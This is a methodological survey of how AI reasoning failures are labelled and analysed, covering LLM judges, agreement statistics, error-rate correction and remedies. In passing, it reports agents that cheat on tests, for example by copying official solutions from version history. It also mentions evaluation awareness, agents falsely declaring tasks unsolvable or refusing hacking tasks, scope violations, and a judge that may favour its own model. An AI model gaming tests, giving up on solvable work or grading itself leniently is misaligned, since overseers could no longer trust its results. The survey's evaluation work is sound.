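*From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested both abilities on 46 medical calculations. Medical experts and a model judge first decided whether each step was correct. The judge agreed with the experts about as often as they agreed with each other, for example on 98% of final answers compared with 96%. When they then named the types of error, the judge agreed with the experts less than people without medical expertise did on all six types reported. For arithmetic errors, its average agreement was 74%, compared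 with 96% for the non-experts. The sample is small and the figures include agreement by chance, but testing only the first ability would have made the judge seem as good as an expert.

### How the order of the checks decided the result

Beesetty's study of school word problems shows in detail how a judge can go wrong. Twelve models produced 2,316 usable records in eleven languages, of which 1,546 were failures. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, looked for evidence of three categories in each record:

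- *Compositional collapse*: the model notices a necessary part of the problem, then drops or misapplies it.
- *Reasoning drift*: the early steps are correct, but a later step introduces an error that spreads.
- *Format instability*: the answer breaks a required format.

Failures with no evidence for any of these went into a fourth category.

The first two definitions overlap heavily. In the pencil trace, the model correctly notes that the ruined box must not count but later multiplies by 12 anyway. This error fits both definitions. The judge found evidence for exactly these two categories in 761 failures, about half of the total. The procedure kept only the first matching category, so the order of the checks determined which category those failures were assigned.

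Beesetty tried all six orders that could make a difference. Depending on the order, collapse accounted for 26.4% to 76.4% of failures, and drift for 14.9% to 64.7%. Collapse was the most common category in three orders and drift in the other three. The 50-point range for collapse equals the share of failures labeled both collapse and something else, so a team can anticipate the problem by counting the failures with more than one label.

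A fixed order also affects some models more than others. Only 11% of Claude Sonnet 5's failures had evidence for more than one category, compared with 72% for the much weaker Neural-Chat-7b. A better method is to report the share of failures that show evidence of each category and let the shares add up to more than 100%. By that measure, the judge found collapse in 50% to 90% of each model's failures. This method removes the effect of the order, but the judge's labels may still be wrong.

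### One judge against two sets of people

They often were, if native speakers are the standard. The first set of native speakers agreed with the judge on correctness (kappa 0.932) but not on collapse (0.093). The judge found collapse in 66% of the failures that set reviewed, while the native speakers found it in 37%. The two sets of native speakers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.659 (95% interval 0.51 to 0.79).

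A second model judge would have been a poor substitute for the second set of people. Beesetty gave the judge's prompt to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which agreed with Claude at 0.33 but with the two sets of people at only 0.06 and 0.09. A team that compared only the two models might have concluded that the category was vague, even though people could apply it fairly consistently.

The prompt caused most of the problem. With the native speakers' instructions, Claude's agreement with the second set rose from 0.147 to 0.636, and its agreement with the first set reached 0.537. Claude found collapse in 44% of the traces, close to the 41% to 42% that people found.

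These figures cover the 106 traces on which Claude and both sets of people gave a definite answer. The new instructions allowed "unclear", which Claude chose for 26 of the 142 traces, so it may have set aside the hardest cases. Leaving those cases out explains little of the improvement, though, because the original prompt scored only 0.147 on the same 106 traces.

Under the original prompt, the judge had to look for evidence of every category in every trace, which may have encouraged it to find some. The native speakers answered one yes-or-no question, and only about wrong answers. There were other differences too, so a sensible starting point is to give the judge the reviewers' instructions word for word and test any later change against the reviewers' labels.

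### The deleted clause

Part of the judge's extra reports of collapse came from the two puppy problems that were missing the words "with spots" in Bengali and Chinese. Beesetty found the missing words by splitting the disagreements by language to see which problems to read closely. The judge reported collapse 4.18 times as often as the native speakers on the round of tests that contained these two problems, but only 1.17 times as often on all the other problems.

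None of the twelve models answered the Bengali or Chinese versions correctly, which was another warning sign. Beesetty had already compared the numbers across translations and found a Chinese problem that described all the apartments as vacant instead of eight per complex, which changed the answer from 40 to 500. That check missed the fault in the puppy problem because the deleted words contained no number. A native speaker who didn't know about the fault noted that the model had counted 702 puppies as unspotted because the text did not mention spots.

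The damaged translations do not fully explain the disagreement between the judge and the native speakers. In the undamaged languages of the same round, the judge still found collapse in 76% of failures, while the native speakers found it in 28%. But this is weak evidence about the judge, because 21 of the 25 failed traces were in Telugu, which Beesetty reviewed personally.

An early sample of six languages nearly hid the problem. The judge found collapse in 62% of failures and human reviewers found it in 59%, but the sample covered the languages in which the models did best, because those reviews came back first. A validation sample therefore has to include the weakest models and the hardest material that the judge will label.

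The study's 2,316 records come from only eight school mathematics problem structures, with the numbers and languages changed. People checked only one category, which a single author defined. Each language had only one reviewer per round, so we can't distinguish a strict reviewer from a difficult language. The judge also graded its own model's answers. A judge that mislabels many individual traces could still rank models correctly, but this sample is too small to test that. The study is good evidence that a judge can fail in this way, but it doesn't show how often other judges do.

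### Human agreement as a ceiling

How well should a judge do? Shi and colleagues estimated a ceiling from people. Two separate panels of three annotators labelled the same 182 failed runs, answering yes or no for each of 18 categories. Kappa between the panels was 0.66. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 0.51 against the panels' combined labels. (The main text of the paper describes the sample differently, as 200 runs and two annotators.)

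The ceiling is a useful guide, because a judge shouldn't be expected to reach 0.9 on categories where people reach 0.66. It isn't a strict limit, because combined labels can be more reliable than either panel's, so a very good judge could agree with them more than the panels agreed with each other. Here, however, a category counted as present if any annotator chose it, so the combined labels also contain every annotator's false alarms.

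The judge's 0.51 is probably somewhat too high, because Shi and colleagues rewrote the category descriptions over 14 rounds to improve agreement on these 182 runs and report no test on other runs. They consider the judge's average of 0.61 on its six best categories close to the panels' 0.71. But they chose those six based on the judge's results in the same sample, so some of that success may be luck.

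The 14 rounds do show how sensitive a judge is to wording. One category covered agents that ran out of time. With a short description, kappa was 0.48. With a longer description that included an instruction to rank this category above others, kappa fell to zero because the judge never chose it. Narrowing a category also moved cases into similar ones. Shi and colleagues tightened "false success claim", which covers agents whose own check wrongly suggested success, and some of its cases moved to "unverified claim", which covers agents that had not checked. They got better results by changing one category at a time.

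They also tried asking about each category separately. A single prompt that listed all the categories and let the judge choose up to three worked better, because the judge answered yes too rarely to the separate questions. Beesetty's judge answered yes too often when it looked for every category, so a team has to test the prompt format with its own judge.

The judge also needs the right information. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied coding agents that work through a command line. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the first part of a run and asked whether the run had already failed beyond recovery. The model recognised 18% of unrecoverable runs when given only the task's name, and 29% when given the task's main requirements. For runs where the agent had ignored a stated requirement, the figure rose from 3% to 22%.

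### What to do with unreliable labels

Shi and colleagues removed six of the 18 categories because the panels agreed too little, including three that one panel had never used. Another of the six covered tests that require something the instructions do not mention. Such failures were probably common, since the audit rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidate tasks as broken. Without that category, the judge could only leave these failures unlabelled or attribute them to the agent. Keeping the category in the prompt but not reporting its rate would have been safer.

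*BIASTRACE* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) also dropped labels, this time because the judge disagreed with people. The researchers studied how models reason about questions that invite social stereotypes, such as which of two people is more likely to use drugs. Two annotators labelled 100 traces, and the researchers compared the annotators' labels with those of the judge, DeepSeek-V3.2.

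| Label | Kappa between judge and people |
|---|---|
| Uses outside knowledge about a social group | 0.84 |
| Makes an unsupported assumption about a group | 0.65 |
| Overthinks | 0.64 |
| Reflects on the purpose of the question | 0.64 |
| Acknowledges possible bias | 0.46 |
| Uses outside knowledge about the topic | 0.30 |
| Missing logic (dropped) | 0.18 |
| Unresolved (dropped) | 0.07 |

The definition of "Overthinks" includes a rule based on a count: the trace returns to the same answer options more than three times. This may be one reason agreement was good even though the name sounds subjective.

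Dropping the last two labels was reasonable, since the judge later labelled about 251,000 traces and the researchers used the results to predict biased answers. But low agreement with a judge doesn't prove a category is unusable, as Beesetty's change of instructions showed. The annotators had not shown that they could apply "missing logic" either, because it never occurred in the 12 traces of their pilot. Ramineni and colleagues found that overthinking was the strongest predictor of biased answers among the behaviours they kept, but they could not compare it with missing logic because they had dropped that label.

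The annotators' initial kappas in the pilot ranged from 0 to 0.80. After they refined the instructions, kappa was 1.00 for six labels and 0.82 for overthinking. These later kappas come from the same 12 traces, so they are a poor guide to agreement on new traces.

### Finding the faulty step

A judge may name the right category of error but point to the wrong place. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 148 records of agents at work in which people marked the errors. Of the models tested on finding and classifying these errors, the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

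A newer model did not solve the problem. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of reported errors that matched a human mark in both place and category. It compared judges that read a whole record at once with the paper's own system, in which GPT-5.4 examines each step separately and also assesses the whole run.

| Judge | Research tasks | Coding tasks |
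|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole record | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4, whole record | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4, step by step | 61.6% | 63.8% |

The gap between the last two rows is so large that dividing up the work almost certainly helped. But the measure ignores errors that the judge never reports, so a judge that reports only the clearest errors can score well and still miss many others. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, a company that makes evaluation tools, so it would also be useful for an independent group to repeat the study.

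Judges do worse when they have to pick the one step that decided the outcome. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports a best average accuracy of 34% across several sets of failed runs, compared with 26% for the same model without the new method. On coding tasks that averaged about 120 steps, the best result was 24%. Experts also disagree about which step was decisive, so some answers scored as wrong may be defensible.

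Any such figure should be compared with a simple baseline. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested an older model, GPT-4o, on 143 of the *TRAIL* records. Given only each step's name, status and attributes, GPT-4o never picked the exact step that was marked. Always picking the middle step was correct in 10% of the research tasks and 3% of the coding tasks. Stronger models have come out since these tests, but for now a judge's choice of step is best treated as a suggestion of where a person should look first.

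### When people check a model's draft

Some teams instead have a model draft the labels and people correct them. Zhao, Li and colleagues did this for 1,794 runs with more than 63,000 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and quoted evidence for them. Two annotators then read each failed run in full, checked the evidence and decided on every label. Their kappa was 0.83 for the cause of the error, chosen from nine categories, and at least 0.94 for its timing, with partial credit for near misses.

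These figures are high for such difficult judgements. The annotators worked separately, but both had seen the same draft, and people tend to accept a plausible suggestion. Suppose two reviewers who hadn't seen the draft would choose the same cause in 60% of runs, and each would also match the draft in 60%. If each accepts the draft without really checking it in 80% of runs, both do so in 64% and agree automatically. In the other 36% they agree 60% of the time, which adds about 22 points. The draft raises their agreement from 60% to 86% without making either of them better at finding causes.

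We don't know whether this happened here. The annotators may have checked every draft carefully, and quoted evidence can help people notice things they would have missed. But Zhao, Li and colleagues report no comparison with annotators who worked without drafts, so their kappas do not measure independent agreement or how well the codebook would work without Claude.

A team can measure how draft labels affect reviewers by giving them a random tenth of the traces without drafts. If agreement is much lower on those traces, the drafts are probably the reason. The team can also insert a few drafts with deliberate errors and count how many the reviewers correct. It should publish the share of draft labels that reviewers changed, for each category and each reviewer. A reviewer who changes almost nothing may have had excellent drafts or may have stopped checking, and the deliberate errors help to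 tell which.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

Even a good judge gives a biased count. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real cases that it finds, and its *specificity* is the share of traces without the error that it correctly leaves unmarked. The observed rate combines the cases it finds with its false alarms:

observed = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

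Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 and that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to model judges:

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge finds dropped conditions in 30% of traces. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.85, the corrected estimate of the true rate is 0.15 / 0.65, or 23%. If the specificity is 0.95 instead, the estimate is 0.25 / 0.75, or 33%. The observed 30% is too high in the first case and too low in the second.

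The "true" rate here is the rate reviewers would have reported, because their labels are the standard for both measures. The correction also doesn't change individual labels, so it doesn't help a developer who wants examples for retraining.

The formula gives unreliable estimates when the judge is poor. If we treat the first set of native speakers as correct, Beesetty's original judge had a sensitivity of 0.73 and a specificity of 0.38. The denominator is then only 0.11, so each extra percentage point in the observed rate adds about nine points to the estimate. Applying the correction to the judge's 76.4% for all failures gives an impossible true rate of 131%. This is only an illustration, because the reviewed sample was not random. A judge this inaccurate needs a better prompt before anyone corrects its counts.

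A rate of zero can be just as uninformative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for customer-transaction agents that recognised only about a fifth of the known error patterns and reported no errors in one set of conversations. Such a result could mean that there were no errors or that the judge cannot detect that kind of error, and only human labels can show which is true.

The team also has to weight the traces properly when estimating sensitivity and specificity, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains. In the earlier example of a stratified sample, a scanner flagged 100 of 1,000 traces. Reviewers found the error in 30 of 50 flagged traces and in one of 50 unflagged ones. Without weights, the scanner appears to have found 30 of 31 errors, a sensitivity of 97%. Weighting changes this to 60 of 78, or 77%. The weighted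 figures give the correct error rate of 7.8%, while the unweighted ones give −28%.

### Comparing two models

If the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models, the comparison keeps its direction but the gap shrinks. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.85, a real difference of 10 points appears as 6.5. The more serious problem is a judge that errs more on one model than on the other. In this invented example, it finds 80% of the dropped conditions in both models' traces but raises more false alarms on model A:

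| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Specificity of the judge | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Real dropped conditions | 231 | 333 |
| Found by the judge | 185 | 267 |
| False alarms | 115 | 33 |
| Total reported | 300 | 300 |

The two models tie in the judge's results, although model B drops conditions almost 50% more often than model A. If the results had shown 320 cases for model A, model A would have looked worse than model B even though it is clearly better.

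Differences like this are plausible because one model's traces may be full records and another's only summaries, or because the judge may be more lenient with its own model. Claude Sonnet 5, which was also the judge, was the only one of Beesetty's twelve models for which collapse remained the most common category after two checks were swapped. Its failures may have been easier to classify, or it may have classified its own output differently. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right.

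*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that using one set of error rates for several models assumes that the judge behaves the same way on all of them. To check this, a team needs human labels for traces from each model, possibly more than it expects. If reviewers find 100 traces without the error and the judge correctly leaves 85 unmarked, the 95% interval for its specificity runs from about 0.77 to 0.91. If the judge marks the error in 30% of a model's traces and its sensitivity is exactly 0.80, the corrected rate would range from about 12% to 29% across that interval.

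The interval for a corrected rate should include this uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a workable method. In that study, GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, and it had recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers resampled whole papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for sensitivity and specificity from the range consistent with these counts. A team comparing models can use the same method, resampling whole problems instead of papers, and calculate the difference between the models' corrected rates each time.

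A report that corrects for the judge's errors should also include the original counts. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, uses a judge that overcounts violations. It reports the uncorrected estimate and a lower bound from violations that software can verify as its main results, and the corrected rate as an additional check. If the correction reverses the ranking of two models, the team needs more human labels before it can say which one fails more often.

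## Testing whether the categories are useful

Reviewers could apply the label "starts by restating the problem" with near-perfect agreement, but it probably wouldn't help a developer understand why a model fails. A label is useful if it separates failures from successes, predicts something the team has not yet seen, or leads to a better remedy. It also has to keep doing so across models and tasks, and over time.

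### Comparing failures with successes

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied debates between AI agents. In most debates, the agents answered a question independently, then read one another's answers and revised their own for up to five rounds. The researchers used language models to build a taxonomy from 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer.

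Three annotators reviewed each of 200 randomly chosen failures. They first described the errors in their own words, and 93.4% of these errors fitted one of the detailed categories. When they then used the taxonomy, the Jaccard similarity between their sets of labels was 0.73, so people could apply it fairly consistently.

To find out which errors were specific to failed debates, Pitre and colleagues had a language model look for errors in 500 successful debates without giving it the outcomes. The model found at least one error in 91.2% of them.

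| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery (the group does not correct a mistake) | 37% | 94% |
| Persistent wrong framing, a type of recovery error | 8% | 60% |
| Consensus (the group settles on an answer in a flawed way) | 51% | 93% |
| Premature consensus, a type of consensus error | 20% | 71% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |

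Pitre and colleagues conclude that agents make mistakes in both failed and successful debates, and that the difference is whether they recover. This is partly true by definition, because one recovery category covers agents who notice a disagreement but do not turn it into a correct final answer, which can hardly happen in a debate that ends correctly. The labels for the two groups also came from different prompts, and only the prompt for failed debates was based on the assumption that something had gone wrong. Communication errors even appeared more often in successes (34.6%, against 18.4% in failures), which the researchers attribute to the prompts.

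A separate experiment by Pitre and colleagues, in the same paper, allows a fairer comparison. It used 152 pairs of debates on the same question, one ending correctly and one incorrectly. A model labelled all 304 debates without access to the outcomes, using a definition of failed recovery that did not mention the correct answer. It marked premature consensus in 134 debates, split nearly evenly between correct and incorrect ones, so the large gap in the table almost disappeared. Hard questions may produce both wrong answers and hasty agreement, and comparing debates on the same question would remove that link. The second definition was also somewhat stricter. Either way, this comparison provides little evidence that premature consensus separates failures from successes.

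A team should therefore label both groups with the same instructions, hide the outcomes from the labelers, and compare attempts at the same tasks. The categories also have to make sense for a correct answer. *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (2026) designed its taxonomy this way to catch models that reach the right conclusion through faulty reasoning.

A category can be very common among failures and still be a poor guide to which runs will fail. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a study of agents that work on visual software, found gaps in how the agents checked their work in 82 of 84 sampled failures, more than any other problem it counted there. But it also found these gaps in 36 of 41 successes. A developer may still want agents to check their work more.

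### Predicting errors in advance

A reviewer can usually find a category that fits a failure after it happens, but predicting which mistake a model will make is harder. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) made such predictions from a theory of human reasoning in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (ICLR 2026). According to the theory, people keep several possible answers in mind but drop some too early when new information seems to match one.

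In one example, either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. It does not follow that Mary has an ace, because John could have a queen and someone else a jack while Sally has her king. About 60% of people say it does follow, because Sally's king matches the first possibility.

The theory is precise enough for software to calculate which wrong conclusion it predicts. Richardson and colleagues generated 383 problems with a predicted fallacy, set them in invented scenarios such as an alchemist's laboratory, and asked 38 models what followed, if anything. On average, 40.6% of a model's answers were logically correct. Models that ranked higher on Chatbot Arena, which is based on users' preferences, were no more accurate, but a larger share of their errors were the predicted fallacies (a rank correlation of 0.36). Earlier,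 *Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus, 2023) found that such fallacies rose from 18% of judgements for GPT-3 to 34% for GPT-4.

People's answers to such problems can depend on the order of the premises, even though it is logically irrelevant. Reversing the order significantly reduced the predicted fallacies in 27 of the 38 models. Half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fallacious answers became correct. This is better evidence for the category than the modest correlation because it comes from changing the problem and observing the result.

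The study tests only one theory, so a cruder rule, such as "models repeat whatever appears next to a matching phrase", might have predicted many of the same errors. The newest models it tested are from early 2025, but the software can generate unlimited new problems, so anyone can repeat the test on current models.

Pitre and colleagues tried to predict their own error labels while the agents were still debating. After each round, a statistical model used changes in the agents' answers and stated confidence to predict whether an error would begin in the next round.

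| Error | Accuracy of the warnings | Accuracy if it never warned |
|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 66% | 56% |
| Failed recovery after disagreement | 58% | 55% |
| Failed recovery after an agent answers "unknown" | 89% | 69% |

For premature consensus, the model gave a timely warning in 69% of affected debates, and 60% of its warnings were correct. It did best on "unknown" answers, where it caught 74% of affected debates and 88% of its warnings were correct. A simple rule that warns whenever an agent answers "unknown" caught more of the affected debates (92%), but a smaller share of its warnings was correct (74%).

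These forecasts predict the label, not whether the final answer will be wrong. The labels were almost as common in correct debates as in incorrect ones, so even a perfect forecast of premature consensus would be of little use for predicting whether the answer is right. A more useful test is whether knowing the categories helps predict an independent outcome, such as success on a new task.

*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a taxonomy helps language models judge if an agent's run succeeded. Language models built a separate taxonomy for each agent system from its own traces, and other models then judged new runs with or without it. As a judge of runs on university-level mathematics, Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.900 without the taxonomy and 0.900 to 0.925 with it, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On command-line tasks, it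 scored 0.84 without the taxonomy and 0.80 to 0.82 with it.

Requiring the models to check each mathematics run against every category lowered their scores by 0.13 to 0.24. The models found real faults in successful runs and wrongly concluded that the runs had failed. The same taxonomies did contain some information about outcomes. On 17 tasks that an agent sometimes passed and sometimes failed, choosing the run with the fewest labels would pick a success 67% of the time, compared with 58% for choosing at random.

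### Testing a remedy against a control

The most practical test is whether a remedy aimed at a category fixes the failures in it. Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, asked four models to work out the results of 427 short programs without running them. They sorted the models' mistakes into nine categories, including misread inputs, skipped statements and computation errors. Computation errors were the largest group. In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash calculated 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 instead of 8.

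For a sample of the computation errors, the researchers wrote and ran a line of code that did the failed calculation correctly. They then gave the model the result, together with the part of its reasoning that was still correct, and asked it to continue. The number of errors fell from 439 to 181, which the paper reports as a 58% correction rate.

Without a control group, we don't know how many of the answers would have been right on a second attempt anyway. People had also found the mistake and written the calculation, which an ordinary calculator tool would not do. The 181 remaining errors are arguably more informative, because the model had the correct number and still got the wrong answer, so the miscalculation was not the only problem. Some models ignored the number, made a separate mistake in a loop, or introduced a new error.

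Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026) included a control in *大規模言語モデルの推論過程誤り分析に基づく推論能力の向上* (roughly, "improving reasoning through an analysis of reasoning errors"). They sorted 583 mathematics problems that Llama 3.3 70B had failed into 21 classes. In 53 of these problems, the model ignored a stated condition. The researchers turned nine of the classes into a short checklist for the prompt, with questions such as whether the model had extracted all the conditions and checked the requirements of each theorem. The control prompt only told the model to pay particular attention to its reasoning.

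| Prompt | Wrong answers, Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong answers, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,117.8 | 677.0 |
| General warning | 1,111.6 | 614.4 |
| Checklist based on the error classes | 1,077.0 | 476.4 |

(The figures are averages over five runs on 4,300 problems.)

The checklist did better than the general warning for both models. In one problem, a friend has at least 200 eggs, with one egg left over whether they are packed in twelves or thirteens. With either the standard prompt or the general warning, the model answered 157, ignoring the minimum of 200. With the checklist, it gave the correct answer, 313.

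For Qwen, the general warning alone produced almost a third of the improvement. Without this control, that share would have been attributed to the error classes. For Llama, the checklist removed only about 3% of the errors that remained under the general warning. Some of the improvement may also come from formatting, because the test marked an answer wrong if it did not match the answer key exactly. In the original analysis, exact matching had rejected about 1,480 answers, but only 583 were left after Yoshida and colleagues removed unfinished answers and those equivalent to the key. They also tested the checklist on problems from the set that had inspired it, and did not report whether errors in the nine targeted classes fell more than errors in the other twelve.

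A stricter control is a checklist aimed at different errors. Cemri and colleagues ran a test close to this on 50 coding tasks. The agent solved 25 without pausing to review its work, 30 when it reviewed its work in its own words, 34 with the general MAST list, and 35 with a taxonomy built from its own failures. The agent solved one more task with the tailored categories than with the general ones, in a single run. When the researchers used taxonomies to choose the best of several finished runs, taxonomies from unrelated fields did about as well as the one from the matching field.

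To find out whether its own categories matter, a team can try each remedy on more than one category. Suppose it reruns 100 failures labelled "dropped condition" and 100 labelled "calculation error", with these invented results:

| Change before the rerun | Dropped conditions fixed | Calculation errors fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 15 |
| General instruction to check the work | 25 | 25 |
| Instruction to list and apply every condition | 45 | 27 |
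| Calculator | 17 | 60 |

The instruction to list conditions fixes 45 dropped conditions, 20 more than the 25 the general instruction would have fixed. It adds almost nothing for calculation errors, while the calculator helps with calculation errors but adds almost nothing for dropped conditions. Knowing the category therefore helps the team choose a remedy, which it would not do if both remedies had worked equally well on both groups.

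The prompts should be of similar length and allow the same amount of computing, since a model may improve simply by reasoning for longer. The team should choose the remedies on one set of problems and test them on another. It also needs to rerun some problems the model already solved, because a remedy can make correct answers wrong.

A category that is no more common in failures than in successes may still point toward a good remedy. In the debates, errors in the use of evidence were equally common in both. Yet when Pitre and colleagues gave agents access to relevant texts on two sets of questions, the failure rate fell from 74.6% to 36.4%. The agents may have lacked evidence more often than they misused it, while the labels mainly recorded misuse.

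### New models and new tasks

Taxonomies go out of date as models change. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which searches for questions that models get wrong, reports that newer models eliminate whole categories of failure and that the remaining errors shift to niche scientific topics. Cemri and colleagues saw a similar change when they automatically redesigned an agent system for olympiad problems. After 92 rounds of redesign, 12 of the 28 failure categories no longer occurred.

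An old taxonomy can also miss failures that earlier models could not have made. A list based on school word problems has no category for an agent copying the official solution from a project's version history. Similarly, a taxonomy made for one task can miss failures in another. Cemri and colleagues compared taxonomies for six fields and found that their detailed categories had an average overlap of only 0.14, compared with 0.50 for broad types of failure such as getting stuck in a loop. Some of the difference may come from naming, since a model wrote each list separately.

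*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) compared three models under the kind of compression their developers might use to save memory. The models did not fail in the same ways. As in Beesetty's study, though, the single label given to each failure depended heavily on the order of the categories. Reversing that order would have relabelled 101 of 140 failures for the Polish model PLLuM, so the paper relied on counts of every error instead.

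A category may still be useful even if no cases of it appear in a new model's traces. The model may be better at avoiding the error, but its developer may also have replaced full traces with summaries that hide it, or the sample may be too small. By the earlier sampling formula, ruling out a rate of 1% or more takes at least 299 traces without a case.

### Versions and the "other" category

Each change to the codebook should get a version number, a date and a note of what changed. Reports should state the codebook version, the model and judge versions, the judge's prompt, the set of tasks, and whether the traces were complete. The team can mark unused categories as inactive instead of deleting them, so old results remain readable and reviewers can use the label again if the failure returns.

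A new version of the codebook also makes trends hard to interpret unless the team relabels some old traces. Suppose reviewers find dropped conditions in 12% of an old model's traces using version 1, and in 7% of a new model's traces using version 2. If relabeling the old traces with version 2 gives 8%, then four points of the five-point drop come from the codebook and one comes from the change of model. This check takes little work if the team keeps a fixed set of old traces for it.

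The team should also track the share of failures in the "other" category for each new model. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026), 22.3% of people's mistaken attempts fitted none of the seven categories, and a share that large could contain several common kinds of error. The team should read the notes on what happened in these failures too, because the kinds of failure can change while the share stays the same.

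This works only if "other" is separate from "unclear". The taxonomy of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues has a "Hard to Analyze" class for errors that are ambiguous or lack context. Adding categories would not help with those errors.

A small "other" category can be misleading too, because reviewers and model judges may force a new failure into a familiar category. For each major new model, a few experts can describe a fresh sample of failures without seeing the list of categories, as the annotators of the debates did. Pitre and colleagues drew random samples from their own collection of failed debates. Samples of 50 included every broad category but only 81% of the detailed ones, while samples of 500 included 95% of the detailed ones. A sample of 50 should therefore reveal a large gap in the taxonomy, but it will often miss a rare new failure.

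## How AI evaluations handle failure analysis now

A reader can judge a published failure analysis by asking six questions:

- Did at least two people label the same cases independently?
- Does the analysis report agreement for each category?
- Did the reviewers or model judges work without knowing which runs had failed?
- Did anyone check the test itself, including its answer key and tools?
- Did the team compare its model judge with people on cases it had not used to adjust the judge?
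- Can outsiders see the individual labels?

### Transcripts at the UK AI Security Institute

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied 6,390 transcripts. (Evaluators often call traces transcripts or logs.) They recorded agents built on nine models attempting 71 hacking tasks, with an average of ten attempts per model at each task. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* explains that the institute wanted to know whether pass rates reflected what the models could really do.

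One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's detector for policy violations in 30% of its attempts. Several agents gave up on difficult tasks, and in about 30% of their messages they wrote something like "the task can't be solved". Two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required a tool call every turn.

Most of these categories describe behaviour that a second reader can find in the transcript, and software can count tool calls exactly. However, the 10% is a share of attempts, while the 30% for giving up is a share of messages, and an agent stuck in a loop could produce hundreds of such messages in a few attempts. AISI's summary also gives no figure for how well reviewers agreed on what counts as refusing or giving up.

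### The seven-step guide

Dubois and colleagues say that much of what evaluators know about reading logs is in blog posts and internal reports, and they wrote their guide to collect it. They work at AISI, its US counterpart CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), the non-profit evaluator METR and several other organisations. According to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the centre contributed lessons to the guide from its own searches for agents that cheat on tests.

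The guide has seven steps:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis, and find out how the task, the agent and the scoring work.
2. Collect the logs in a database and deal with incomplete runs.
3. Read some of them, including passes, failures and successes that look suspiciously quick.
4. Replace the general question with one that visible signals can answer. "Why did the agent fail?" might become "Was a tool missing?", which an error message such as "command not found" can settle.
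5. Build a scanner for those signals, which can be a simple program or a language model.
6. Validate the scanner against labels from people.
7. Use the results, either to flag a problem that needs action or for statistical analysis.

AISI has also built free software for this work with Meridian Labs. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists ready-made scanners for refusals, unavailable commands and signs of evaluation awareness.

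The sixth step covers reliability in the most detail. Dubois and colleagues recommend a stratified validation sample that covers every category, passes and failures, and cases where the scanner's result was uncertain. If a scanner reports only what it finds, people should also read transcripts it did not flag. One careful person is enough for an objective label, such as whether a tool call worked, but a subjective label needs several. Ideally, these people do not know what the scanner found or what the researcher hopes to find.

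Following two other pieces of advice would have prevented problems described earlier. A team should make any change to a definition in the text that people and the scanner share, not only in the scanner's prompt. It must also validate the scanner again after switching to a different model.

The guide suggests giving the scanner the original scores where they provide useful context, and it does not recommend hiding from reviewers whether a run passed. Showing the outcome makes sense in a search for cheating, but it can introduce hindsight bias into judgments of whether the reasoning was sound.

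### One researcher and 400 transcripts

The guide's example is a scanner for refusals in hacking tasks. It has four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and critical refusal, where the agent never attempts the task. One researcher labelled the validation set, on the grounds that refusals are fairly objective.

An indirect refusal, in which the agent avoids the task without saying so, is harder to identify than an explicit one such as "I can't help with that", because a reviewer has to decide whether an agent that strayed from the task was unwilling or confused. Labels from a second reviewer would have shown how often that decision is difficult.

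The scanner agreed with the researcher on 99.0% of 400 transcripts. This is excellent overall, but the four errors could include every case in a category with only four examples. After seeing this result, Dubois and colleagues widened their definition of indirect refusal and ran the scanner on the same validation set again. The 99.0% therefore applies to the old definition, and the guide reports no test of the new one on fresh transcripts.

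The wider definition of refusal includes agents that declare a task unsolvable. AISI's earlier study counted these under "resigning", separately from refusing, so the refusal rates in the two documents measure different behaviours.

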